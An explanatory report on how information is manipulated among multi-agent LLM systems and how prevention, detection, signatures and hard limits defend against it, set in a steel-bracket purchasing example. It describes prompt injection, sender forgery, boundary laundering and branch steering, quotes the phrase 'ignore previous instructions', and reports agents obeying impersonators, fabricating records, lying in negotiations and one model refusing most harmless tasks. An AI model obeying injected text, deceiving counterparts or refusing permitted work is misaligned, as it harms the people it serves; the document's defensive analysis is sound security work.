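# Detection versus prevention as defences against manipulated information in multi-agent AI systems

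## How information is manipulated among AI agents, and the defences compared

A multi-agent system consists of two or more AI agents that make their own decisions and affect one another through messages or a shared environment. Each agent is a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by predicting how a text continues, together with software that lets the model plan a step, act through tools such as a browser or a payment service, observe the outcome and start again. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) adds that the agents may hold private information, may serve different owners, and often communicate in free text where older distributed software would use a rigid interface. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, counts any channel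 through which one agent affects another as a link between them, including a file that both can read and write.

Each agent acts on what it reads, so anyone who controls part of what it reads can steer it. Manipulation of information means deliberately altering, forging, selecting or inventing what an agent reads so that it acts as the attacker wants. Defenders can try to prevent manipulated information from taking effect, or they can try to detect it and react, which works only if a person or program notices it.

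### Why agents that read text are exposed

Conventional software can keep commands apart from data. A database that receives a query with marked slots for user input treats whatever is in those slots as data, even if it looks like a command. An LLM has no such slots, because, as David C (2025) explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, it receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's document as one run of text and predicts what comes next. If a recruiter asks an LLM to score job applications, for example, and an applicant hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it, the model may well comply. This kind of manipulation, in which an agent mistakes data it reads for an instruction, is called prompt injection.

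Telephone networks once had the same weakness. Switches took their control signals over the same line as the callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could command the switch. The solution, described in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) on the blog Schneier on Security, was to send commands over a separate channel, which became standard in the 1980s. An LLM receives commands and data through the same channel.

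*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) defines a separation score, which measures how well a model distinguishes instructions from data by comparing its output when a piece of text appears among the instructions with its output when the same text appears among the data. A model that made no distinction would respond identically in both cases. An ideal model would never treat data as an instruction, and real models probably fall somewhere between. Recent models still fall well short of the ideal. In the test environments of *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026), attackers got several models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4, to treat text returned by a tool as the user's own words more than 95% of the time. The strongest attacks combined forged wording with forged formatting, and training one open model to resist the wording left it vulnerable to the formatting.

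Agents also pass on what they have read, usually in their own words. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that this constant summarising and merging leaves provenance (the record of where information came from and what has happened to it since) partial or ambiguous. They describe a small experiment on 100 news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article, then GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote the article in different styles and tried to answer the questions from each new version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, even though there was no attack. Newer models would presumably lose less. An agent at the end of such a chain has little evidence for judging the original source.

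### A purchasing system

Suppose a manufacturer uses AI agents to buy steel brackets. A research agent reads suppliers' web pages and summarises them. A supplier's agent, which the manufacturer neither built nor controls, quotes prices. A planning agent weighs the summaries and quotes and decides what to order from whom, and a payment agent transfers the money. The manufacturer's agents share a memory that lists approved suppliers, their bank details and the prices of earlier orders.

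Part of this example already exists. Reid and colleagues report that Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, within limits Walmart sets, though the suppliers still use human negotiators. When they consulted industry in mid-2026, they found few organisations that connect several agents by design, so the example is slightly ahead of common practice.

### Five attacks on it

An attacker who is after the manufacturer's money has five routes, which differ in where the falsehood comes in.

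An attacker can manipulate information by altering a message in transit. For example, the supplier's agent quotes $4 a bracket and names its bank account, but someone on the network between the two firms swaps the account number. The planning agent then receives a genuine quote with a false account number. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested how far such tampering can go. The attacker could rewrite only the messages addressed to one agent in a team of three to six, and did not know how the team was organised. With GPT-4o behind all the agents, the attack succeeded in over 40% of cases in every setting and in over 70% in most. Inserting an extra, harmful function into a working program succeeded at least 73% of the time. Changing a correct multiple-choice answer to a wrong one was harder, with success rates as low as 41%. He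 and colleagues suggest that other agents accept an added function more readily because the requested program still works.

These rates are for an attacker who already has access to the channel between agents. That is a strong assumption when all the agents run inside one program and communicate by function calls. It is more plausible when messages cross a network, where exchanges between agents often lack rigorous checks of sender and content, according to *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025).

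An attacker can forge a message's sender without intercepting any messages. For example, a stranger can write to the payment agent under the planning agent's name and ask it to settle an invoice. In a case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a tester on the chat service Discord changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the tester and the agent had already been in contact, the agent checked the account's user ID and detected the impersonation. In a new channel, it accepted the same false name and complied with requests to shut down, delete files and reassign administrator access. The simplest forgery is a sentence in the message that attributes the request to someone in authority, which is how *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, defines impersonation.

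Some workflows identify an agent by its position in the sequence instead of by name. After a failed call, any process that answers from the right position is therefore accepted as the genuine agent, according to *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026), which reports this pattern in 77 execution traces, 52.4% of its sample. More generally, *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agentic systems infer identity from the conversation and role descriptions, whereas traditional distributed systems require cryptographic proof. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) changed the identity that a subordinate agent displayed but kept its model the same, so they could attribute shifts in authority to the label. Across 16 agent systems, the coordinating agent acted on a risky response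 in 72.0% of cases on average even when another agent had contradicted it.

An honest agent can do damage by relaying poisoned content. The attacker puts text meant for AI readers on a supplier's web page, the research agent reads it, and that agent's summary tells the planning agent to prefer the supplier. The sender is genuine and the message arrives unaltered. Such planted text is common where agents read. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 injection attempts in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, 60 of them duplicate posts from a single actor. The count does not show how many agents obeyed. There is some evidence that agents are less guarded towards one another: *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) cites another study's success rates of 41.2% for direct prompt injection and 82.4% for attacks that exploited trust between agents. A planted instruction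 can also tell each agent that reads it to pass it on, so that it spreads much like a computer virus.

A genuine agent can also lie. The supplier's agent is what it claims to be and nobody tampers with its messages, but it states that the brackets passed a load test that never took place, or that another buyer will take the stock within the hour. Game theorists call such unbacked claims cheap talk. Reid and colleagues list further forms, such as claiming to have finished a job, overstating one's need for a shared resource, or dealing fairly for a long time and then defecting when the stakes are highest. The bad-faith bargaining they cite comes from simulations. They add that the supplier may never have asked for the lie, since an agent's bargaining strategy can take shape while it runs. It is debatable whether such a lie is deliberate, but the buyer's financial loss is the same.

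The remaining route, a falsified environment or memory, needs no message to the victim. The attacker changes information that agents look up, for example by overwriting the supplier's bank details in the shared memory or planting listings that make $6 look like the going rate for a bracket. Every agent that looks up this information then takes it as fact.

An accident shows how hard it can be to correct such a fact. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025. Another agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a fitting name. Reid and colleagues report that every agent that came across the file treated it as proof that the list existed, and that four agents searched for the list for four days while humans repeatedly told them it did not exist. An attacker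 with write access to a shared store could try to produce the same effect.

Whether a case counts as this attack or as relayed content depends on the agent being considered. The poisoned supplier page falsifies the research agent's environment, while the planning agent receives the false information through another agent's honest report.

### Four defences

Take an attacker who wants the payment agent to send the $40,000 for 10,000 brackets to the wrong account.

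Prevention keeps manipulated information from taking effect, whether or not anyone notices it. For example, the manufacturer might let the research agent pass on only a form with fields for supplier number, price and delivery date. The form would then have no field for an instruction hidden on a web page.

An origin check is a cryptographic test of who sent a message and whether anyone changed it on the way. The payment agent's software would accept a payment order only if the order carried the planning agent's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce.

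A detector is a procedure that decides from observations whether manipulation is taking place and raises an alarm if so. Here it might compare each order with earlier ones and flag the first payment to an unfamiliar account. Its false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and its miss rate is the share of manipulated cases it lets pass. Both rates change when the attacker is adaptive, meaning that it knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it.

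A hard limit is a cap on permissions, money, rate or reach that holds whether or not anyone notices an attack. If the bank lets the payment agent send no more than $50,000 a day, the theft of $40,000 may still go through, but a theft of $500,000 in one day cannot. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues ask for constraints on permissions and resources that bound the worst case, and David C likewise wants designers to constrain what the system can do through safeguards that contain no LLM. Residual risk is the likelihood and size of harm that remain once all the defences are in place.

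One common defence is a classifier that reads incoming messages and blocks those that look like injections. By the definitions above, this filter is a detector, though Reid and colleagues list such filters under prevention because they act before any harm occurs. It stops only what it recognises, and calling it prevention obscures its two error rates. The miss rate is the share of manipulated messages that get through, and the false alarm rate is the share of honest quotes that are blocked.

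### The argument for relying on detection

The case for leaning on detectors where prevention stops short has three premises:

1. Defenders cannot prevent all manipulation.
2. Manipulation strong enough to matter leaves a trace.
3. An alarm comes in time to act on.

If all three premises hold, a manufacturer that cannot keep every falsehood out of its purchasing system can still catch the expensive ones before the money is gone. If the second fails, the detector has nothing to find, and if the third fails, the alarm comes too late to prevent the loss. The premises seem plausible, and the following sections test them.

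David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one databases have for injection attacks. A purchasing system also has to read what suppliers write.

The second starts from the premise that an attacker gains nothing until the system does something it would not otherwise have done, such as paying a new account or accepting a higher price. A detector can look for that difference. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues cite work by Wang and Wellman on spoofing, a tactic for misleading other traders in financial markets. Spoofers could adapt to evade successively refined detectors, but the tactic became less effective as they did so. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues caution that more sophisticated strategies could still emerge. The premise rules out only harmful attacks that are undetectable in the sense that everything the defender observes has the same probabilities as it would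 without the attack.

David C expects that an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, so failed tool calls may reveal its early stages. The purchasing system also allows some time to respond. If the quote arrives on Monday and the payment goes out on Friday, an alarm on Wednesday leaves someone two days to call the supplier and ask for its account number.

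## What prevention stops and what it leaves

Developers try to prevent prompt injection by training models to ignore instructions that arrive as data, and by building software around the model that limits what it can do if it follows one anyway. The argument for relying on detection starts from the premise that these measures cannot stop all manipulation.

### Training models to resist

Developers train models to rank their user's instructions above text from a web page or an email. They report how often attacks still succeed in the system card, a description of safety tests published with a new model. VentureBeat reported that the rates in Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 varied widely by working environment. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the agent operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By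 the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with additional safeguards.

The rates for Claude Opus 5, published in July, are much lower, though they come from other tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark of injections hidden in content, attacks succeeded with one attempt in 0.2% of cases and within 15 attempts in 2.0%. Attacks on Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, succeeded within 15 attempts in 16.5% of cases, and those on GPT-5.6 Sol in 20.0%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* attributes the benchmark to the security firm Gray Swan and adds that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios.

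Such rates are less reassuring if the attackers did not adapt, and an attacker can try 15 times without learning anything. With a 0.2% chance of success per attempt, 15 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 3% of the time, so a rate of 2.0% is no evidence that the attackers improved as they went. Anthropic also tests its models against adaptive attackers, including through a live bug bounty that pays outsiders for successful attacks.

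Measured attack success depends heavily on which attacks are used. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 949 cases built from a fixed set of attacks, and none succeeded. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attackers beat the same model within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating their result as evidence of immunity, citing a large public competition in which adaptive attackers had some success against every frontier model.

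Opus 5 was also among the models that mistook a tool's text for the user's in the role-spoofing tests described earlier. A model that makes this mistake cannot reliably tell the two sources apart, though this does not necessarily mean it will obey harmful text.

Even a very low success rate adds up over many attempts. If an attacker plants instructions on 1,000 pages that the manufacturer's research agent reads, and each has a 0.2% chance of succeeding, the attacker can expect about two successes. Training makes a successful attack less likely but doesn't rule it out, so some designers assume the model will sometimes be fooled and build the system accordingly.

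### Separating the plan from the data

The best-known design of this sort is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It develops an idea that the programmer Simon Willison put forward in 2023, to divide the agent's work between a model that can act but never reads untrusted text and a model that reads untrusted text but cannot act. Suppose a buyer asks for 10,000 brackets from whichever approved supplier quotes the lowest price. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

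1. A privileged model reads the buyer's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the quotes, extracts the price from each, picks the lowest, places the order and pays.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. Whenever the program needs a fact from a supplier's message, the interpreter hands the message to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, and the privileged model never sees it.
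4. The interpreter tags every variable with its source and with who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy (a small function that the system's operator writes) examines the call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies it.

Suppose a quote contains a hidden instruction to pay a different account. The quarantined model may well follow it and return the attacker's account number, but it cannot add a payment, because the program is already written and the model cannot change it. The injection can only alter the value of a variable, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. The tag on that value shows that it came from the quote, so if the policy permits payments only to account numbers from the approved list, the interpreter refuses the call.

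The program ensures that only trusted information determines which actions the agent may take, in what order and under what conditions. Researchers call this property control-flow integrity. False data can still end up inside a permitted action, and the policies deal with that danger.

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in office work, team chat, banking and travel. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues report that CaMeL stops nearly all of its injection attacks and still completes a comparable share of tasks.

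*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that keeps the separation but lets the planner choose each step in light of earlier ones. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for secrecy and one for trustworthiness. When the agent combines data, the result's labels are at least as strict as those of each source. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla another, only Ben may read a summary of both. Likewise, a single untrusted email makes everything the planner concludes from it untrusted, and a policy can then bar the planner from consequential actions such as writing to an outside address.

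This rule would soon stop an ordinary agent from working, because the agent reads every tool result in full. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables and lets a quarantined model extract only answers in a set format, such as a number or a date. A date leaves an attacker little room for an instruction, so the policy can treat it more leniently than free text.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. With the policy checks off, practical attacks worked against every planner that Costa and colleagues tried, including FIDES, so hiding the data was not enough on its own. Hiding the data also made FIDES 6.3% less useful than a basic planner when the checks were off. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic planner when both ran on GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1.

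Planning in advance is much harder for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because it normally looks at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with a branch for each thing the screen might show. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks.

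The plans kept injected instructions from adding any action, but they also reduced the number of tasks the agent could complete. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete undefended, the protected agent completed 62 (57%) when it had five attempts at each, and 31 (28%) on the first attempt. It also processed 1.88 times as much text as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES processed 29.6 times as much, because it called the planner again with the whole history at every step.

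### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL protects each agent separately, and an agent treats a message from another agent as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated how this can fail with three agents that each ran CaMeL. A coordinator was supposed to have a database agent look up job applicants and a notification agent send a summary to a colleague named Julie. The database contained a planted instruction, which the coordinator and the database agent correctly handled as untrusted data. The coordinator then put the summary into its message to the notification agent, whose privileged model treated the planted text as part of its instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

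Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and they prove that it is a general problem for agents arranged in a hierarchy. If an agent with a tool that returns untrusted data has a subordinate, some request will lead the agent to write the tool's output into the subordinate's instructions. If the agent has only a superior, it can report the output upwards, and some request will lead the superior to write it into the next instruction it sends down. In both cases an attacker's text helps determine an agent's plan. The proof assumes only that agents can pass along what their tools return, which is much of their purpose.

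Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction compartment and a data compartment. The receiving agent's privileged model reads only the instruction. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and tags travel with the data from agent to agent. In the purchasing system, the planning agent could tell the payment agent to "pay the supplier the agreed amount" and put the amount in the data compartment.

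To test it, Peters-Gill and colleagues divided the tools in each AgentDojo setting among two to four specialised agents under a coordinator. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded and the share of tasks the system completed when not under attack.

| Model | Attacks, no CaMeL | Attacks, CaMeL per agent | Attacks, multi-CaMeL | Tasks, no CaMeL | Tasks, CaMeL per agent | Tasks, multi-CaMeL |
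|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Every attack that succeeded against the agents with individual CaMeL was a case of boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped them all. With GPT-4.1, though, it also made the system fail more than two thirds of the tasks it could otherwise do. With GPT-5.5, task completion fell by about 21 percentage points with no measurable security benefit in this test, because no attack in the set had worked on that model even before multi-CaMeL was added. Multi-CaMeL does protect the model against attacks outside the set, and the Gray Swan result for GPT-5.5 suggests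 that some exist.

Fable 5's low starting point came instead from refusing 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because the benchmark itself looked like an attack. It completed 91.1% of the remaining tasks without CaMeL and 84.4% with either version of CaMeL.

The losses were smaller on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks. With multi-CaMeL, GPT-5.5's score fell from 87.5% to 79.5% and GPT-4.1's from 81.2% to 48.2%. Most failures arose because the program fixed its plan before seeing any data. Sometimes a subordinate agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued anyway. A purchasing agent could make the same mistake with a quote for 1,000 brackets instead of 10,000. Peigné and colleagues named this trade-off between collaboration and security the "multi-agent security tax" in the title of a 2025 paper, which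 *ORBIT* (2026) cites.

### Dealing with another company's agent

Multi-CaMeL works only if both agents use its two compartments. The manufacturer can impose that on its own agents, but it doesn't control the supplier's agent, which can write anything.

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) puts the barrier entirely on the user's side. An LLM translates each incoming message into fixed fields, such as a price per night or a star rating. A conventional program then discards every field not on its list and every value of the wrong type. Names, which have to be free text, become labels, so even if a hotel calls itself "ignore previous instructions", the user's assistant receives only something like "hotel_3". An attacker may fool the LLM, but the program still filters everything the LLM writes.

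Another firewall works in the opposite direction, making the user's personal data less precise before the assistant sees them. A home address, for example, becomes "the Paris area", so the assistant cannot reveal the exact address. This firewall never reads the outside agent's messages, so the outside agent cannot manipulate it.

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the pair with 864 attacks in travel planning, real estate and insurance. Over several turns of conversation, an outside agent tried either to extract private information (a privacy attack) or to change what the assistant did, such as by steering the user's choice or triggering an unauthorised action (a security attack). With GPT-5 in all the roles, the success rate fell from 84.7% to 10.2% for privacy attacks and from 60.4% to 3.4% for security attacks. Claude Sonnet 4 still leaked private information in 16.8% of privacy attacks, down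 from 72.9%.

In the travel setting, translation into fields alone cut the success rate of security attacks against GPT-5 from 55.3% to 1.1%. At least a fifth of privacy attacks still succeeded with either firewall alone, and 7.8% succeeded with both.

Unlike CaMeL, these firewalls barely reduce usefulness. Ratings of the finished travel plans mostly rose, though Gemini 2.5 Pro covered somewhat fewer of the user's requirements. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that the assistant worked better without irrelevant details and sales pressure. Travel booking also suits the method, because prices, dates and room types fit into fields. The attacking agent could react to the assistant's answers, but the attacks came from a general benchmark, so the results do not show how well the firewalls would work against an attacker who had studied their list of fields.

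### What still gets through

A false price can pass through preventive defences because it is data, not an instruction. Suppose the supplier's agent quotes $3.80 for brackets it does not have. CaMeL's quarantined model extracts the number correctly, a firewall accepts it as a plausible price, and the program orders from the lowest bidder, as the buyer asked. The manufacturer loses its money even though every component worked as designed.

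Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that fictitious prices and invented ratings pass their check. They add that the firewall may even help a liar, because removing the sales talk from an offer gives the assistant less reason to be suspicious. They consider this ordinary fraud, which markets have long handled with platform checks, legal liability and reputation, but they concede that future markets for AI agents may lack such institutions.

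Accurate data can mislead too. About three quarters of the security attacks that got past both firewalls used genuine products or add-ons, mostly insurance, that suited the seller more than the user. An insurance policy the user does not need fits the fields as well as one the user needs.

False data can also decide which branch of a plan the agent takes, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. In one of their attacks, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement led the agent to a site the attacker chose, because the plan already included a step for dismissing cookie notices. They tried two checks, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model for its opinion, and found attacks that got past each. Similarly, if the purchasing system's plan is to order from a second supplier when the first is out of stock, a false out-of-stock notice would be enough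 to divert the order.

A policy can catch some manipulated information, as long as the tags are correct. A rule that allows payments only to accounts on an approved list fails once an attacker overwrites the list, because the false account number then comes from a trusted source. Abdelnabi and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the user's stored information is sound.

Tags can also be wrong because of a software flaw. Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL's interpreter can miss indirect influences, a criticism that Peters-Gill and colleagues accept. For example, a program might set "urgent" to "no" and change it to "yes" only if the supplier's message mentions a shortage. If the message doesn't mention one, "urgent" keeps its trusted label, even though its value depended on the message. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, so its guarantee is currently more secure for the design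 than for the program that implements it.

Other tasks cannot be planned in advance. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same tool calls, in the same order, and the same final answer solve it whatever the stored data are. A request to complete today's items on a to-do list is not data independent, because the tools needed depend on the items.

Purchasing often involves unexpected replies. A supplier may say that it can deliver only in two lots, or that customs now requires another form, and a useful agent has to act on that. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that designs which fix the plan beforehand fail in open conversation between agents because the assistant has to take some of its direction from an outsider.

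The remaining loss comes from rules that work as intended. If the payment agent may pay only accounts on the approved list, it will refuse to pay a supplier who really has changed banks. A message format with no field for partial deliveries will drop the supplier's offer to send half the brackets early. The manufacturer can add an exception or a field each time, but every addition also gives an attacker something to use.

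### Whether redesign can close the gaps

Designers who put prevention first think further engineering can solve much of this. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) proposes replacing CaMeL's restricted Python with a purpose-built language with bounded loops and simple, explicit conditions, so that software can check more of a program before it runs. Foerster and colleagues think many tasks that seem to depend on untrusted data can be planned in advance, with better prompts, training on similar tasks and more checks written into the plan. They also found that success depended mainly on the planning model, so the method should become more useful as models improve.

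The results so far partly support them. In the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-4.1's score by about 54 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by about 21. A 21-point drop is still large for a company that wants its purchasing done, and a stronger planner does not protect it from a lie in a quote.

The opposing view is that agents cannot deal with the unexpected without leaving these gaps. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved. David C takes the same position. Abdelnabi and colleagues, who favour prevention, accept that nobody can confine a general web-reading agent to fixed fields, because its job is to read free text. The manufacturer's research agent is one such agent. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest checking prices against a trusted reference source. This would work for a standard bracket with a published market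 price, but a part made to order may have no reference price. They also suggest having the assistant flag implausible values, such as €30 for a five-star hotel room in central Paris, which is a form of detection.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they have different manipulations in mind. Where one organisation controls all the agents and can specify the work beforehand, the evidence favours the prevention-first designers. Their designs can keep injected commands from adding actions, even though such commands can still mislead the models. But software cannot tell from a supplier's message alone whether the brackets exist. The premise that defenders cannot prevent all manipulation therefore holds, mainly because statements can be false and agents must sometimes take direction from outsiders. Good prevention removes the attacks with the most conspicuous traces, such as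 a command in the middle of a price list, so detectors are left with the harder task of finding false quotes that look much like honest ones.

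## What cryptographic origin checks prove and what they do not

Of the five attacks on the purchasing system, origin checks counter messages altered in transit and forged senders. They also protect the shared memory if every entry carries its author's signature. They do much less against an honest agent that relays poisoned content, or against a genuine supplier that lies.

Security guides treat these checks as a basic precaution. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks*, for example, recommends them for traffic between a model, its document retrieval system, and its tools.

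### A signed quote, step by step

Suppose the supplier's agent offers 10,000 brackets at $4 each and names its bank account. When the two firms first did business, the supplier generated a pair of keys. It kept the private key secret and gave the manufacturer the public key, which the manufacturer's staff confirmed by telephone. The quote then goes through these steps:

1. The supplier's software writes the quote in a canonical form, with the fields in a fixed order and no stray spaces, so that both firms compute from exactly the same characters.
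2. It runs this text through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a 256-bit number. Changing one digit of the account number produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one.
3. It computes a signature from the hash and the private key, and sends the quote and the signature together.
4. The manufacturer's software hashes the quote it received and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits. If someone swapped the account number on the way, the test fails.

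The supplier sends the message *m* with the signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, H(*m*)), where H is the hash function and *sk* the private key. The manufacturer accepts *m* only if Verify(*pk*, H(*m*), *s*) returns "true" for the public key *pk*. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but making one requires the private key. Ordinary software signs and verifies the messages, so neither firm's language model has to handle keys or check signatures.

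If the planning agent forwards the signed quote with its payment order, the payment agent's software can also check that the order's account number matches the one the supplier signed. A hijacked planning agent then cannot substitute another account, though it can still order unneeded brackets.

A copied signature remains valid, so an eavesdropper who recorded last month's payment order could send it again and have the manufacturer pay twice. To prevent this replay, the signed text includes a timestamp and a nonce, a random number used only once. The payment agent's software rejects any order more than, say, five minutes old and any nonce it has already seen, so it needs to store only the last five minutes' nonces. The signed text should also name the recipient, because otherwise someone could pass off a quote meant for one buyer as an offer to another.

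*aiAuthZ* (2026) applies these measures to the instructions people give their agents. Each user message carries a nonce, a timestamp and an HMAC, a code computed with a secret key that sender and receiver share. Software on a separate machine that the agent has no credentials for then decides whether to allow a tool call. The authority for the call must come from the latest verified human message, not from other text the model has read. An HMAC works well inside one company, but it can't settle a dispute between two companies over who sent a message, because either holder of the shared key could have produced the code. A supplier's signature can, because only the supplier could have produced it.

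### Signed logs and attested software

Signed messages make good evidence if nobody can secretly edit the record of them. In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash also covers the previous hash: *h*₅ = H(*h*₄ ‖ *r*₅), where *r*₅ is the fifth record and ‖ joins two texts. Anyone who alters the fourth record changes *h*₄, so *h*₅ no longer matches. But an attacker who controls the whole log can recompute every later hash, so someone else has to hold a copy of the latest hash. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) addresses this by having both parties sign the record of each interaction and by publishing hashes covering these records on a public blockchain, so that neither party can rewrite their shared history alone.

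The log has to record what regulators want to know about an automated decision, which *Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (2025) lists as the code and model, the data, the policies in force, the platform and the time. With such records and verified identities, investigators can find out which other agents dealt with a compromised one. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) adds that if several agents from one provider fail at the same time, the provider itself may be the target. The log helps with this investigation after the theft, but it does not stop the payment.

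A signature ties a message to a key, but it does not show which program used the key. Remote attestation can show this. When a computer loads the agent's software, protected hardware hashes the program and signs the hash with a key that never leaves the hardware. Another firm can then check whether the agent is running the approved version by comparing this hash with the one it expects. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference design for systems run by agents, recommends attesting the model that an outside provider serves, because a compromised provider could send proposals that look proper in form.

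Attestation checks the agent's program, not what the agent has read since it started. A prompt injection doesn't change any files, so a hijacked agent still passes. According to the same reference design, an agent under sustained pressure may also drift from its explicit instructions without any change to its parameters. Standards for attesting agents are at an early stage. *Governed Individuation* (2026) cites a draft on "dynamic attestation" that Jiang and Wang submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force in November 2025.

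### What current agent protocols sign

The signed quote above goes further than the common protocols do by themselves. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents from different firms find one another and exchange messages. Each agent publishes a card listing its address, abilities and login methods. AG2 is a framework for building agents, and its *Card Signing* documentation explains that the card needs protection because a client reads it before having any reason to trust the agent. Anyone who could swap the card could send the client to another host, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities the agent lacks.

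Version 1.0 of A2A therefore supports signed cards. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, software converts the card to canonical form and signs it. The signature comes with the name of a key and the address where the client can fetch that key. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that the client also needs a policy on whose keys to accept and what to do when an issuer revokes one. Without such a policy, an attacker could sign a false card with their own key and supply that key's address.

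Card signing is also optional. Under the specification, cards *may* carry signatures and clients *should* verify them when present. In AG2, the operators at both ends have to turn it on. A client that accepts unsigned cards gains little from checking the signed ones, because an attacker can leave the signature off.

More importantly for the purchasing system, the signature covers the card and not the quote. According to Tyk's *A2A security*, a software vendor's guide, A2A puts each message's credentials in the headers of the web request, outside the message itself. An encrypted connection protects the quote while it travels, but after it arrives, the planning agent cannot prove to the payment agent what the supplier wrote. If the two firms want signed quotes, they have to add the signatures themselves, as the AAM/5C design recommends for every A2A message. The same gap affects later updates,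 such as a new delivery date, which A2A lets a supplier's server send to an address the buyer has registered. Tyk warns that outsiders can forge these updates if the receiver does not check the sender's credentials.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. The July 2026 version no longer keeps sessions, so each request has to carry its own details. According to the project's list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), clients should identify themselves on every request, but a name that a client gives itself does not prove its identity. Access tokens prove permission, and a recent extension lets a company issue them centrally for all its staff (Model Context Protocol blog). A token shows that the caller may use a server but does not guarantee that the server's answer is accurate.

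Reid and colleagues recommend that publishers sign the tools they release and that registries let agents check a tool before calling it. This stops someone from tampering with a known tool. It does less against tool squatting, which *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) defines as the deceptive registration or misrepresentation of a tool. A squatter can sign a lookalike with a valid key, and the check will correctly show that the squatter signed it, so an agent is protected from this attack only if it already knows whose signature to expect.

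### What signatures buy: the Byzantine generals

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows exactly how much signatures help when some participants are dishonest. It describes generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander orders his lieutenants to attack or retreat, but any of the generals, including the commander, may be a traitor. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants obey the same order and that, if the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

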